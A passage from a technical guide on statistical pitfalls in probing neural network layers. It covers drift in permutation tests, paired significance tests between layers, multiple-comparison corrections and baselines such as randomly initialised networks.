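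For within-run scores, the simplest solution is to train a separate probe for each run. Giving a single probe the run's label may not be enough. With the opposite codes described above, the probe would have to compute the XOR of the unit's state and the run's label, which a linear probe cannot do.

### Averaging the activity itself

Researchers sometimes average activity across trials before analysing it, which can hide information in individual trials. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for half of the nouns, −1 for the other half and 0 for verbs. The average is 0 for both classes, but the activation on any single trial determines the class.

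In *What does the mean mean?*, Tlaie, Shapcott and colleagues (2024) examined whether average responses matter for processing in the brain. They reasoned that, if so, the response on a single trial should resemble the average response to the same stimulus more than the average response to a different one, and animals should make fewer mistakes on trials where this resemblance is stronger.

In their first dataset, mice reported whether they noticed direct stimulation of neurons in the part of the cortex that processes touch. Both conditions largely held. In the second, mice turned a wheel to show which of two patterns had the higher contrast, while researchers recorded from 71 brain areas. Tlaie and colleagues analysed the 14 areas that carried the most information about the task.

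Single trials in the second dataset resembled the average response to the same stimulus, with median correlations from 0.56 to 0.89. But they resembled the average response to the other stimulus almost as much, and the difference between the two correlations rarely exceeded 0.1. The resemblance was also a weak predictor of whether the mouse would choose correctly. The areas scored between 0.51 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

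When Tlaie and colleagues sorted the trials into two groups by similarity of activity and averaged each group separately, the responses in the second dataset became much more specific to the stimulus. The same stimulus could apparently produce more than one consistent pattern, which the overall average had blurred. However, the separate averages did not predict the animals' choices any better, so the brain may not use these patterns for the task.

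This evidence comes from brains, whose responses vary when a stimulus is repeated. An artificial network without internal randomness responds identically every time, so averaging repetitions of one input loses nothing. Averaging over different inputs can lose information. Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged over 50 sentences for each word, which is reasonable for studying a fixed property of the word but could erase a property that depends on the sentence.

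### Identical agents with different results

Within-run estimates also show how much runs differ. Papadopoulos and Psannis trained agents to play a public goods game, in which each agent repeatedly decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The agents saw only how many players had contributed in the previous round. Two of the five players learned by trial and error, and the other three followed fixed strategies.

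Papadopoulos and Psannis measured the mutual information between what an agent observed and what it did, using the last 4,000 of 12,000 rounds. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, changing nothing else. For the learning agents, the mutual information averaged about 0.62 bits but ranged from 0.000 to 0.918. It was above 0.6 bits in 66 runs and below 0.3 in 16. They conclude that a value from one run describes that run and not the learning algorithm.

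The information varied even for a player with a fixed strategy. This player contributed only if the majority had done so in the previous round, and its values ranged from 0.004 to 1.000 bits because the other players determined how much its observations varied. A low value can therefore mean that the input hardly varied rather than that the agent ignored it. Mutual information between a layer and a target depends on the inputs in the same way, although these figures are for actions.

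### Permutation tests on drifting data

Researchers use shuffling to test for significance as well as to correct for bias. In a permutation test, an estimate counts as significant if it exceeds, say, 95% of the estimates from shuffled data. The test assumes that the trials are interchangeable. If two variables both drift over time, the trials are not interchangeable, and the test can give a significant result even when the variables are unrelated.

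Suppose a unit is on 90% of the time in the first half of a recording and 10% of the time in the second. A target variable changes in the same way, but within each half the two are independent. If K is the half of the recording, I(T;Y|K) is 0. In the pooled data, however, the unit and the target agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which gives 0.32 bits of information. Shuffling the whole recording brings this close to 0, so the original estimate looks highly significant.

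Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how often such errors happen. Their agents started by acting at random and gradually explored less, so their behaviour drifted. The researchers paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. For each pair, they calculated transfer entropy, the information that one agent's action gives about the other's next action beyond what the other's current action gives. At a 5% significance level, the permutation test should have flagged about 100 of the 2,000 pairs, but it flagged all of them. In a second game, where agents moved along a corridor and their reward depended on how many arrived together, it flagged 1,999.

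The same thing happened with ordinary mutual information, for which the test flagged all 400 pairs, and with random sequences of zeros and ones that drifted independently. Removing the drift but keeping the overall proportion of ones lowered the rate to 5.8%. Giving each agent a different exploration schedule made no difference. Keeping exploration constant reduced the rate only to 23.5%, probably because learning also changes behaviour.

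Drift can create a false difference between layers. If one layer's activations drift during a recording and another's stay stable, any target that also drifts will share information with the drifting layer in the pooled data, and an ordinary permutation test will come out significant.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, found a similar problem in neuroscience. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the reward an animal expects from an action. The researchers simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly and compared those rates with expected rewards from unrelated simulated sessions. A standard regression analysis classified 42% of the neurons as representing the expected reward from one particular action, when chance would give slightly less than 10%. Adding trials did not help,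 because weaker relationships count as significant when there are more trials, which is justified only if the trials are independent.

### Remedies for drift

Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies:

- **Exclude early training.** They analysed only the last 4,000 rounds, after exploration had levelled off.
- **Shuffle within blocks.** They divided the 12,000 rounds into 32 blocks and shuffled one agent's actions only within each block. In the example above, shuffling within each half would preserve the 82% agreement, so the original 0.32 bits would no longer stand out.
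- **Condition on training time.** They also shuffled within blocks, but calculated the information with the block already known, much like I(T;Y|K).

The table shows how often each remedy still flagged unconnected pairs. The target is about 5%.

| Remedy | Public goods game, one learner | Public goods game, four learners | Corridor game, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude early training | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
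| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Condition on training time | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, although no remedy was fully reliable with four learners in the public goods game. When they made one agent copy another's previous action 4% of the time, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, compared with 58.0% for conditioning and 48.5% for excluding early training. But it can miss slow influences. When the influence followed a gradual trend, shuffling within blocks detected 43% of the links, compared with 57.5% for excluding early training.

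The blocks must also be short enough that the data drift little within each one. When artificial data changed noticeably within each block, the false positive rate rose to 31.75%. This may explain why Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that an earlier study's method of shuffling within blocks failed to solve the problem they studied. They attribute the failure to the lack of a complete model of how neural activity changes over time.

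Their remedy was to compare each neuron's activity with the expected rewards from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron that represents expected reward should match its own session better than the others, whereas a drifting neuron should match them all about equally well. In one set of real recordings, the share of neurons that seemed to represent the expected reward from a particular action fell from 32% to 3.6% with this test. The test is less sensitive than the standard method. It detected 29% of the simulated neurons that represented such a reward, while the standard method detected 42%. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses a related approach for the side on which a stimulus appeared, comparing neural activity with artificial sessions that follow the same rules as the real ones.

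Other common forms of shuffling preserve short-term patterns but don't prevent false positives caused by a trend. The block shuffle in *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) keeps the order within each block but rearranges the blocks, so each one loses its place in the trend. A circular shift moves a series forward in time and attaches the end to the beginning. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* applies it to each session separately before pooling, and describes it as suitable for signals that share slow changes. But in the two games, Papadopoulos and Psannis found false positive rates of 100% and 98.2% with circular shifts. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats circular shifts as a restricted kind of permutation test, and the proofs it cites for permutation tests on time-dependent data assume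 that the data do not drift.

Researchers can also avoid pooling data from different times. Papadopoulos and Psannis estimated the information separately for each round, using data from 30 or 50 runs, and then averaged over rounds. This flagged 3 of 60 unconnected pairs, but 60 tests are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. The method suits actions, because contributing to the pot means the same thing in every run. For hidden units, it would combine data from networks with different codes, so researchers would have to align the units first or use repeated episodes of a single trained network.

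## Paired significance tests between layers

The permutation tests described above check whether a single score is higher than chance would produce. Claiming that layer 8 encodes part of speech more strongly than layer 4 requires a test of the difference between the two layers' scores.

### Why separate tests are not enough

A significant result for layer 8 and a nonsignificant result for layer 4, each tested separately, do not show that the layers differ. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* explains why with two experiments. One estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant (p = 0.012). The other estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which is not. The difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

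Testing each layer separately against zero bits does not show whether two layers differ. With enough data, nearly every layer of a trained language model will carry significantly more than zero bits about part of speech.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists comparing separate tests as a mistake. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles, which found this mistake in about half of the articles that varied two factors at once.

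### Pairing removes shared variation

The standard error of 14.1 assumes that the two estimates vary independently, but estimates from layers of the same network usually don't. A run that learned part of speech well tends to score high at both layers, and an ambiguous word is hard to classify from either. A paired test removes this shared variation by using only the differences between the two layers.

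The table gives invented values of usable information for eight runs.

| Run | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 bits | 0.70 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Layer 8 is ahead by 0.05 bits on average. The scores vary much more than this between runs, with standard deviations of 0.15 bits for layer 4 and 0.16 for layer 8. A t-test that ignores the pairing gives t ≈ 0.6, which is nowhere near significant. But the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.035 bits, and the paired test gives t ≈ 4.1. The reason is in the formula for the variance of a difference:

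Var(S₈ − S₄) = Var(S₈) + Var(S₄) − 2 Cov(S₈, S₄)

S₄ and S₈ are the two layers' scores. Their correlation across the runs is 0.98, so the covariance term cancels nearly all the variance.

Researchers can also pair by input. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that probes on layers 1 and 2 give to the correct value y on a held-out trial, with layer states t₁ and t₂. The difference for that trial is

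D = log₂ q₂(y|t₂) − log₂ q₁(y|t₁)

This is the difference between the two layers' pointwise scores, and its average estimates the difference in usable information. As before, H(Y), the uncertainty about the target without any input, cancels out, so researchers don't need to estimate it. But both probes must predict the same target on the same trials.

### Five paired tests

The table summarises five common methods and their results for the eight runs. All five methods assume that the pairs are independent of one another, or nearly so.

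| Method | Null hypothesis | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The mean difference is zero | The mean difference is roughly normally distributed | p ≈ 0.005 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The differences are symmetric around zero | None | p ≈ 0.016 |
| Sign-flip test | Each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign | None | p ≈ 0.016 |
| McNemar test | Each layer is equally likely to be the only one that gives the right answer | Every score is right or wrong | Not applicable |
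| Paired bootstrap | None; it gives an interval for the mean difference | There are enough pairs to represent the population | About 0.03 to 0.07 bits |

The paired t-test gives t = 0.05/(0.035/√8) ≈ 4.0 here. The researcher compares this with a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of pairs. The normality of the paired differences matters most when there are few pairs, which is also when it is hardest to check.

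The **sign-flip test** avoids the assumption of normality. If the two layers are equivalent, exchanging their labels in any run would have been just as likely, and this reverses the sign of that run's difference. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the observed mean difference, 0.05 bits.
2. List all 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the eight differences, and calculate the mean for each.
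3. Count the assignments whose mean is at least as far from zero as 0.05.
4. Divide this count by 256.

Four assignments qualify: the observed signs, all plus signs, and the reverse of each. The p-value is therefore 4/256 ≈ 0.016. If run 4 had also favoured layer 8, only two assignments would have qualified, and p would have been 2/256 ≈ 0.008, the smallest two-sided value possible with eight runs.

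The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** replaces the differences with their ranks by absolute size, starting at 1 for the smallest. The researcher adds up the ranks of the negative differences and checks how often random signs would give a sum at least as extreme. Run 4 has the only negative difference, which is also the smallest, so the sum is 1. Again, 4 of the 256 sign assignments are at least as extreme.

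Ranking the differences limits the influence of outliers, but this can be a drawback when comparing usable information. Suppose layer 8 has 0.1 bits more usable information than layer 4 on 90 words and 2 bits less on 10 words. The average difference is (90 × 0.1 − 10 × 2)/100 = −0.11 bits, so layer 4 has more usable information on average. Yet the ranks add up to 4,095 for the words that favour layer 8 and only 955 for the others, so the Wilcoxon test strongly favours layer 8. Researchers who want to compare average information should test the mean.

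The **McNemar test** compares the accuracies of two probes. Suppose that probes on layers 4 and 8 classify the same 1,000 words. Both are right on 880 words and both are wrong on 40, while only layer 4's probe is right on 30 and only layer 8's on 50. Their accuracies are therefore 91% and 93%. The test uses only the 80 words on which the probes disagree. Its p-value is the probability that 80 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 30, which is about 0.03. A test that treated the two accuracies as independent would give p ≈ 0.10. The McNemar test ignores how confident the probes were, so it can miss differences that a comparison in bits would detect.

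In the **paired bootstrap**, the researcher draws pairs at random with replacement, keeping each pair's two scores together, until the new sample is as large as the original. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, calculates the mean difference in each sample, and takes the middle 95% of these means as the 95% interval. This interval is too narrow when there are few pairs. For the eight runs, it extends about 0.022 bits either side of the mean, compared with 0.029 for an interval based on the t distribution.

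Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-PEFT Probing*, used both the McNemar test and the paired bootstrap. They retrained single layers of the image encoder in a model that reads images and text. Retraining layer 1 with one method improved accuracy by 2.14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 2.64), and retraining layer 2 with another improved it by 2.08 points (1.57 to 2.58). Both p-values were below 10⁻¹⁵. But each test compared a retrained model with the original, so neither shows that the choice of layer mattered. Showing that would require a paired test between models retrained at different layers with the same method.

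### The smallest possible p-value

With n paired runs, the smallest two-sided p-value the sign-flip test can give is 2/2ⁿ. This is 2/8 = 0.25 for three runs and 2/32 ≈ 0.06 for five, so reaching the usual 5% level takes at least six runs (2/64 ≈ 0.03). The Wilcoxon test has the same limits. A t-test on three runs can give a much smaller p-value, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and three values are too few to check this.

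Xiang (2026), in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, trained small language models that received each word's paragraph number separately from the word's position in the text. Replacing the true paragraph numbers with regularly spaced ones made predictions worse, and random numbers made them worse still. This order held in all three runs on each of three text collections. Xiang calls the evidence directional because even a one-sided test on three runs cannot give a p-value below 0.125.

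Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had a similar limit in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, which studied why language models invent references. They amplified neurons they had linked to errors, and accuracy fell for all five parts of a reference, which included author and year. Their one-sided Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.031, or 1/32, the lowest value possible with five pairs. A two-sided test would have given 0.06, however large the effects.

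### What counts as one observation

Whether each input can count as a separate pair depends on the claim. Even thousands of inputs to one network describe only that network. For a claim about an architecture or a training method, the unit of replication is the training run, so the sample size is the number of independent runs. A claim about language models in general would need models of different designs.

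Makin and Orban de Xivry illustrate the mistake with a study of 10 participants, each measured before and after an intervention. With one data point per participant, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. If the researchers treat the 20 measurements from the same 10 people as independent, the threshold falls to 0.44.

Tafazoli and colleagues compared rat visual areas using unpaired tests that treated each of the 771 units as an observation, but the units came from only 26 rats. If units from the same rat tend to resemble one another, they provide less evidence than 771 independent observations would. Some probes recorded from several areas of one rat, so averaging the units in each area and comparing the averages within rats would give a paired test for those areas.

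#### Words from the same document

Even for a claim about a single network, words may not be independent, because those in one document share a topic and a style, and often repeat. Suppose that a sample has 100 documents of 100 words each, and that the differences D for two words from the same document have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the average difference is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 ≈ 6 times as large as it would be for independent words. The 10,000 words therefore give about as precise an average as 1,700 independent ones, and correcting for the correlation reduces a t value of 3 to about 1.2.

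A simple solution is to average D within each document and run the test on the 100 averages. The bootstrap can instead resample whole documents. Xiang used this kind of bootstrap, keeping the conditions paired, to calculate confidence intervals for the effects of changing paragraph numbers.

#### Overlapping training data

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts called folds, train a probe for each layer on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. This gives ten differences in score between two layers, but any two training sets share eight of their nine folds. If the data happen to suit layer 8's probe, most of the differences will favour layer 8.

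A t-test that treats the folds as independent therefore understates the uncertainty. The sign-flip test has the same problem, because it assumes each fold's sign could flip independently of the others. A common correction to the t-test replaces 1/k in the variance of the mean, where k is the number of folds, with 1/k + (test size/training size). For ten folds this is 1/10 + 1/9 ≈ 0.21 instead of 0.1, which makes the standard error about 45% larger.

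A single fixed test set avoids overlapping folds, but the result may then depend on how the probes happened to train. In the ELMo experiments described earlier, changing the probe's random seed changed which layer had the higher accuracy. Researchers should therefore also retrain the probes several times and average the results for each network.

#### Runs and inputs together

A study with several runs and many test inputs has two sources of chance variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which accompanied the release of a set of BERT models trained from different seeds, proposes the "multi-bootstrap" for this situation. Its purpose is to compare training procedures, but it can be adapted to layers:

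1. Calculate D for every run and every test word, and arrange the results in a table with one row per run and one column per word.
2. Draw rows at random with replacement, as many as there are runs. Draw columns in the same way, keeping words from the same document together.
3. Average D over the chosen rows and columns.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

Suppose there are five runs and 10,000 words. Variation between words gives the average difference a standard error of 0.01 bits. The true difference also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, which contributes a standard error of 0.05/√5 ≈ 0.022 bits. The combined standard error is √(0.01² + 0.022²) ≈ 0.024 bits. An average difference of 0.03 bits is three standard errors from zero if the researcher considers only variation between words, but about 1.2 after accounting for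 variation between runs as well. Testing a million words would lower the combined standard error only to about 0.022 bits, so reducing it substantially requires more runs. As with any bootstrap, the interval will be too narrow if there are only a few runs.

### Testing many layers

A network with 12 layers has 66 pairs of layers. If all the layers were equally informative, testing every pair at the 5% level would still give about three significant differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/66 ≈ 0.0008. A sign-flip test needs at least 12 runs to reach this level, so eight are not enough. Comparing only neighbouring layers leaves 11 tests, for which nine runs are enough.

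The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false positive. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts the results up to that rank as significant.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to 120 tests in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, which investigated whether language models could change their own activations to raise a score. They compared two kinds of feedback on the same sentences across four models, three datasets and five layers per model, using a paired t-test for a probe's output and a McNemar test for the models' reports. After correction, 45 tests were significant, but all the effects were small (less than half a standard deviation for the probe's output). A significant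 effect at one layer and none at the next would not show that the two layers differ, for the reason given at the start of this section.

Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so tests on them are far from independent, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be. A sign-flip test can account for this dependence by flipping the signs of all of a run's differences together. The researcher then compares the largest standardised difference among the 66 pairs with the largest one under each of the other sign assignments. With eight runs, this test can reach p = 2/256 after correcting for all 66 comparisons.

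### Choosing the peak and then testing it

Many studies pick the layer with the highest score and then test whether it beats the others. Using the same data for both steps biases the test, because chance probably inflated the highest score. Suppose that 12 layers are equally informative and their scores have independent errors of the same size. On average, the highest score will exceed the lowest by about 3.3 standard errors of a single score. The standard error of a difference is √2 times as large, so an ordinary test would give a z statistic of about 2.3, above the usual threshold of 1.96. The difference between the highest and lowest scores would usually be significant even though no layers differ.

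Makin and Orban de Xivry call this kind of reuse circular analysis. The simplest way to avoid it is to choose the peak with one half of the data and test it on the other half. For a claim about a training method, the halves should contain different runs.

Researchers can also report which layers could plausibly be the best. To construct this confidence set, they do the following for each layer:

1. Calculate how far every other layer is ahead of it on average, divide by the standard error, and record the largest value.
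2. Estimate, with sign flips or a bootstrap, how large this value would be by chance if all layers were equally good.
3. Keep the layer unless the recorded value is larger than 95% of the chance values.

The set will then contain the true best layer in about 95% of experiments. The set might be layers 7 to 10, and often the data can't locate the peak more precisely than that.

Running a bootstrap, recording the best layer each time and reporting the middle 95% of these layers can give an interval that is too narrow. If two layers are truly equal, whichever was ahead in the original sample will tend to be ahead in the resamples too.

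### Layers are not independent observations

Chen and colleagues also tested whether scores change with depth, and their method shows a less obvious way to choose the wrong unit of replication. They trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer language model, to detect errors in each part of a reference. They then calculated the rank correlation between layer number and probe score.

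| Part of the reference | Correlation with depth | p-value | Best layer | 95% interval for the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI (a publication's identifier) | 0.76 | 0.0000004 | 48 | 46 to 48 |
| Authors | 0.60 | 0.0003 | 46 | 44 to 46 |
| Title | 0.55 | 0.001 | 64 | 62 to 64 |
| Venue | 0.37 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 to 48 |
| Year | −0.52 | 0.003 | 2 | 2 |

The p-values match a standard formula for 32 independent observations, so each layer tested counted as one observation. But the layers are not independent, because each builds on the output of those before it, and all the probes for one part of a reference used the same references. The probes' scores therefore form a fairly smooth curve across the layers. Even a score that drifted at random from one layer to the next would often have a correlation of 0.6 with depth. If the 32 layers were equivalent to only eight independent observations,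 the p-value for authors would be about 0.12 instead of 0.0003.

Chen and colleagues also used a permutation test to show that the five curves differ. The test shuffled the labels of the five parts across all the scores. This breaks up the smooth curves, so the test has the same flaw.

The intervals for the best layer are probably also too narrow. Chen and colleagues describe 10,000 resamples, with random noise of 0.001 added to the scores to break ties. The main uncertainty more likely comes from the test data. The references covered 50 topics, about ten of them in the test set, and the model's accuracy varied greatly between topics. Drawing whole topics at random and finding the best layer each time would account for this variation.

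The curves may well have different shapes, since the score for authors rose from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46, while the score for year declined. To test a trend properly, a researcher could calculate the correlation between score and depth separately for each topic, then test whether their average differs from zero. This would support a claim about this one model, but a claim about how such models are trained would need a correlation for each of several training runs.

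### A test that detected the scale of the activations

A paired test can be correct in all these respects and still give a significant result when the layers don't differ in how much information they encode about the variable. In the earlier example of two uninformative layers, a t-test detected a bias in the estimator. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) reports a similar failure in real networks, where the test detected changes in activation size.

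Majhi measured how much image classifiers separate different classes, such as cats and dogs. Each image gives a point in the space of a layer's activations, reduced to five dimensions, so each class forms a cloud of points. Majhi draws a ball of radius r around every point and finds the region where the balls of the two classes overlap. This region has an Euler characteristic, a number that depends on how many separate pieces, holes and cavities the region has. The total overlap is the sum of the absolute values of this number over a range of radii.

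This total is a sum over radii, so it has units of length. If training doubles all the activations, the distances between points double, and so do the range of radii and the total, even though the classes are no more mixed than before.

The main experiment used five training runs of a 20-layer classifier, each with 12 checkpoints. For each pair of successive checkpoints, Majhi divided the test images into eight folds, passed each fold through both versions of the network and ran a sign-flip test on the eight differences. With 5 runs, 5 stages of the network, 45 pairs of classes and 11 steps between checkpoints, this came to 12,375 tests. The last two stages contain the same activations, so a fifth of the tests are duplicates. Majhi used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for the 45 pairs of classes in each run, stage and step.

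Majhi first used the raw total, then repeated the tests after dividing it by the largest radius, which makes it dimensionless.

| | Raw total | Dimensionless total |
|---|---|---|
| Significant changes, out of 12,375 | 5,633 | 2,707 |
| Significant changes in the first epoch, out of 1,125 | 1,125, all increases in overlap | 687, of which 485 were decreases |
| Changes between epochs 50 and 60 | Significant in all 225 tests of the earliest stage | 136 decreases, all in the deepest stage |

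The raw total rose for every pair of classes during the first epoch, at every stage and in every run, which would mean that the classes became more mixed. Majhi describes all of these results as being in the wrong direction, because overlap fell relative to chance in that epoch. The activations had spread out so much that the raw total for randomly relabelled images grew twentyfold in the deepest stage. "All" is a slight exaggeration, since the dimensionless version also showed 202 significant increases in that epoch. Later in training, the raw total changed in the earliest stage, where the activations were shrinking but the overlap relative to chance was constant.

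The test was sound. When Majhi applied it to data with shuffled labels, it gave false positives 5.2% of the time at the 5% level. The raw total did change, but the change was in scale. More images or more runs would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The dimensionless results fit the expected pattern better. Of the 2,707 significant changes, 2,026 were decreases in overlap. The deepest stage had 873 of these decreases and the earliest had 42. Most of the significant changes came in the first eight epochs. The later changes are less certain because the 45 tests in each group share the same images, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows for only some kinds of dependence between tests. A stricter correction that allows for any kind of dependence left 254 significant changes, all from the first epoch. With eight folds, however, no test in a group can be significant under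 this correction unless at least 31 of the 45 reach the minimum p-value.

These tests compared moments in training rather than layers, but activation size also differs between layers, so the same error can occur. Mutual information itself does not depend on scale, but estimates with fixed-width bins do, and so can the score of a probe with a penalty on large weights. An easy check is to multiply one layer's activations by ten and repeat the analysis. If the result changes, the test is at least partly measuring scale. Majhi also suggests comparing the direction of a significant result with the direction in which the same statistic changes when the labels are random.

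Removing the units doesn't solve every problem. The Fisher ratio, which divides the squared distance between two class averages by the variance within the classes, also has no units. In the same paired tests, it and two other statistics based on averages or distances changed significantly at almost every step and in both directions, even in the earliest stage, where the overlap barely changed. The dimensionless total can mislead too. Majhi compared 48 pairs of networks that differed only in whether training had penalised large weights. The dimensionless overlap in the deepest stage was significantly lower with the penalty in 1,743 of 2,160 tests. But it was lower by at least as much for randomly relabelled images, and relative to that baseline, 32 of the 45 pairs of classes were more mixed with the penalty than without it.

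## What a layer's score should be compared with

Probe scores depend on the choice of baseline as much as Majhi's measure of overlap does. Suppose a probe on layer 8 identifies part of speech with 90% accuracy. Guessing "noun" every time might be right for 25% of words, a probe on the word vectors alone might reach 85%, and a probe on layer 8 of an untrained network might reach 83%. The table shows what a researcher learns if layer 8 beats each common baseline.

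| Baseline | What a higher score at layer 8 suggests |
|---|---|
| Chance, or always guessing the most common label | A probe can predict the variable from layer 8 |
| Layer 8 with shuffled labels | The probe found a real relationship, and the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself |
| The input or embedding layer (the word vectors) | The network's computation made the variable easier to extract |
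| Layer 8 of the same architecture with random weights | Training made the variable easier to extract |
| Layer 8 after trained embeddings and random blocks | Training the blocks, and not only the word vectors, made the variable easier to extract |

(A block is the set of computations that turns one layer of a transformer into the next.)

A score can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) trained linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from the final activations of a network that designs molecules step by step. For numerical properties, they report R², the share of a property's variance that the probe explains, which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. R² was 0.996 for a molecule's size and 0.586 for its drug-likeness, which the network's training had rewarded.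 When the labels were shuffled, the probes fell to chance, so the scores reflected real relationships.

An untrained network with the same architecture did almost as well. Its R² was 0.581 for drug-likeness and within 0.036 of the trained network's for every property. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had clearly changed something, and A S and colleagues conclude that their probes could not detect the change. They used a single random initialisation, but the gap for drug-likeness is so small that other initialisations would be unlikely to alter the conclusion.

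Researchers have often assigned a variable to particular layers without making this check. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) discusses three earlier studies of where speech models encode phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Their results pointed to different layers, and none of the studies reported how well probes could identify phonemes in an untrained model.

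### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which standard analyses seemed to find regions that predicted social emotions.) The test has three steps:

1. Calculate a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy at layer 8. Call it S.
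2. Randomise the network's weights and repeat the whole analysis, including the training of the probe. Do this B times to get the scores S₁ to S_B.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks with S_b ≥ S) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p = 4/101 ≈ 0.04. The 4 and the 101 both include the trained network, because it would be equally likely to take any rank among the 101 if training made no difference to the score.

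Without the added 1, p would be zero whenever no random network matched the trained one. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages return p-values of zero for shuffled data, and describes them as especially dangerous in multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction, for instance, leaves a p-value of zero unchanged. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula with the added 1 is exact for shuffled data. One condition is that no shuffle is equivalent to another or to the original order.

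With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. Neither is small enough for a Bonferroni correction over the 12 layers of the smaller BERT, which requires p ≤ 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. Meeting this threshold takes at least 239 random networks, or 2,868 probes if each layer has its own.

Another correction needs less computation and works like the sign-flip test for many pairs of layers. It compares each layer's standardised score with the highest standardised score from each random network. With 100 random networks, p can still be as low as 0.0099 after correcting for all 12 layers.

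### Sentiment, part of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three variables, with 100 randomised networks for each.

The first experiment used the smaller BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Linear probes predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative from the average of its activations. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random networks. The gap between the two grew in the later layers, so a more sensitive experiment might find a difference there.

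The part-of-speech probes used the activations for individual words in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers of BERT, and only in these layers was it significantly higher than in the random networks. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain information about part of speech, since the word vectors already contain much of it and random layers preserve it.

The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents the locations of places. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations for each place name. The random networks in this experiment kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the blocks. Their R² was already about 0.45 at the embedding layer and fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained model scored slightly higher than the random networks in the early layers and about 25 standard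 deviations higher by the final layers.

The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in the word vectors. That conclusion requires the later layers to score higher than the embedding layer's R² of 0.45, not just higher than the 0.38 from random blocks. Random blocks make the coordinates harder to extract, so a model that only preserved the embedding layer's score would still beat 0.38.

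The part-of-speech result does not show that the middle layers differ from the others, because each layer was tested separately. The same formula can test the difference between two layers, since it works for any score. Suppose that accuracy rises by 0.02 from layer 1 to layer 6 in the trained network, but falls by between 0.01 and 0.08 in each of 100 random networks. Then p = 1/101, which is good evidence that training changed how accuracy varies with depth. A paired test on the inputs is still needed to check whether the 0.02 rise within the trained network could be due to chance.

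### Baselines that change the ranking of layers

Chance and the embedding layer each provide one number for the whole network. Subtracting it from every layer's score leaves their order unchanged. Random networks provide a different number at each depth, so they can change which layer comes out ahead, as in this invented example:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, trained network | 0.80 | 0.78 |
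| Probe accuracy, random networks | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The variable is slightly easier to extract from layer 2, but training made more difference at layer 8. A claim that layer 8 encodes the variable would therefore be right only if it referred to the effect of training.

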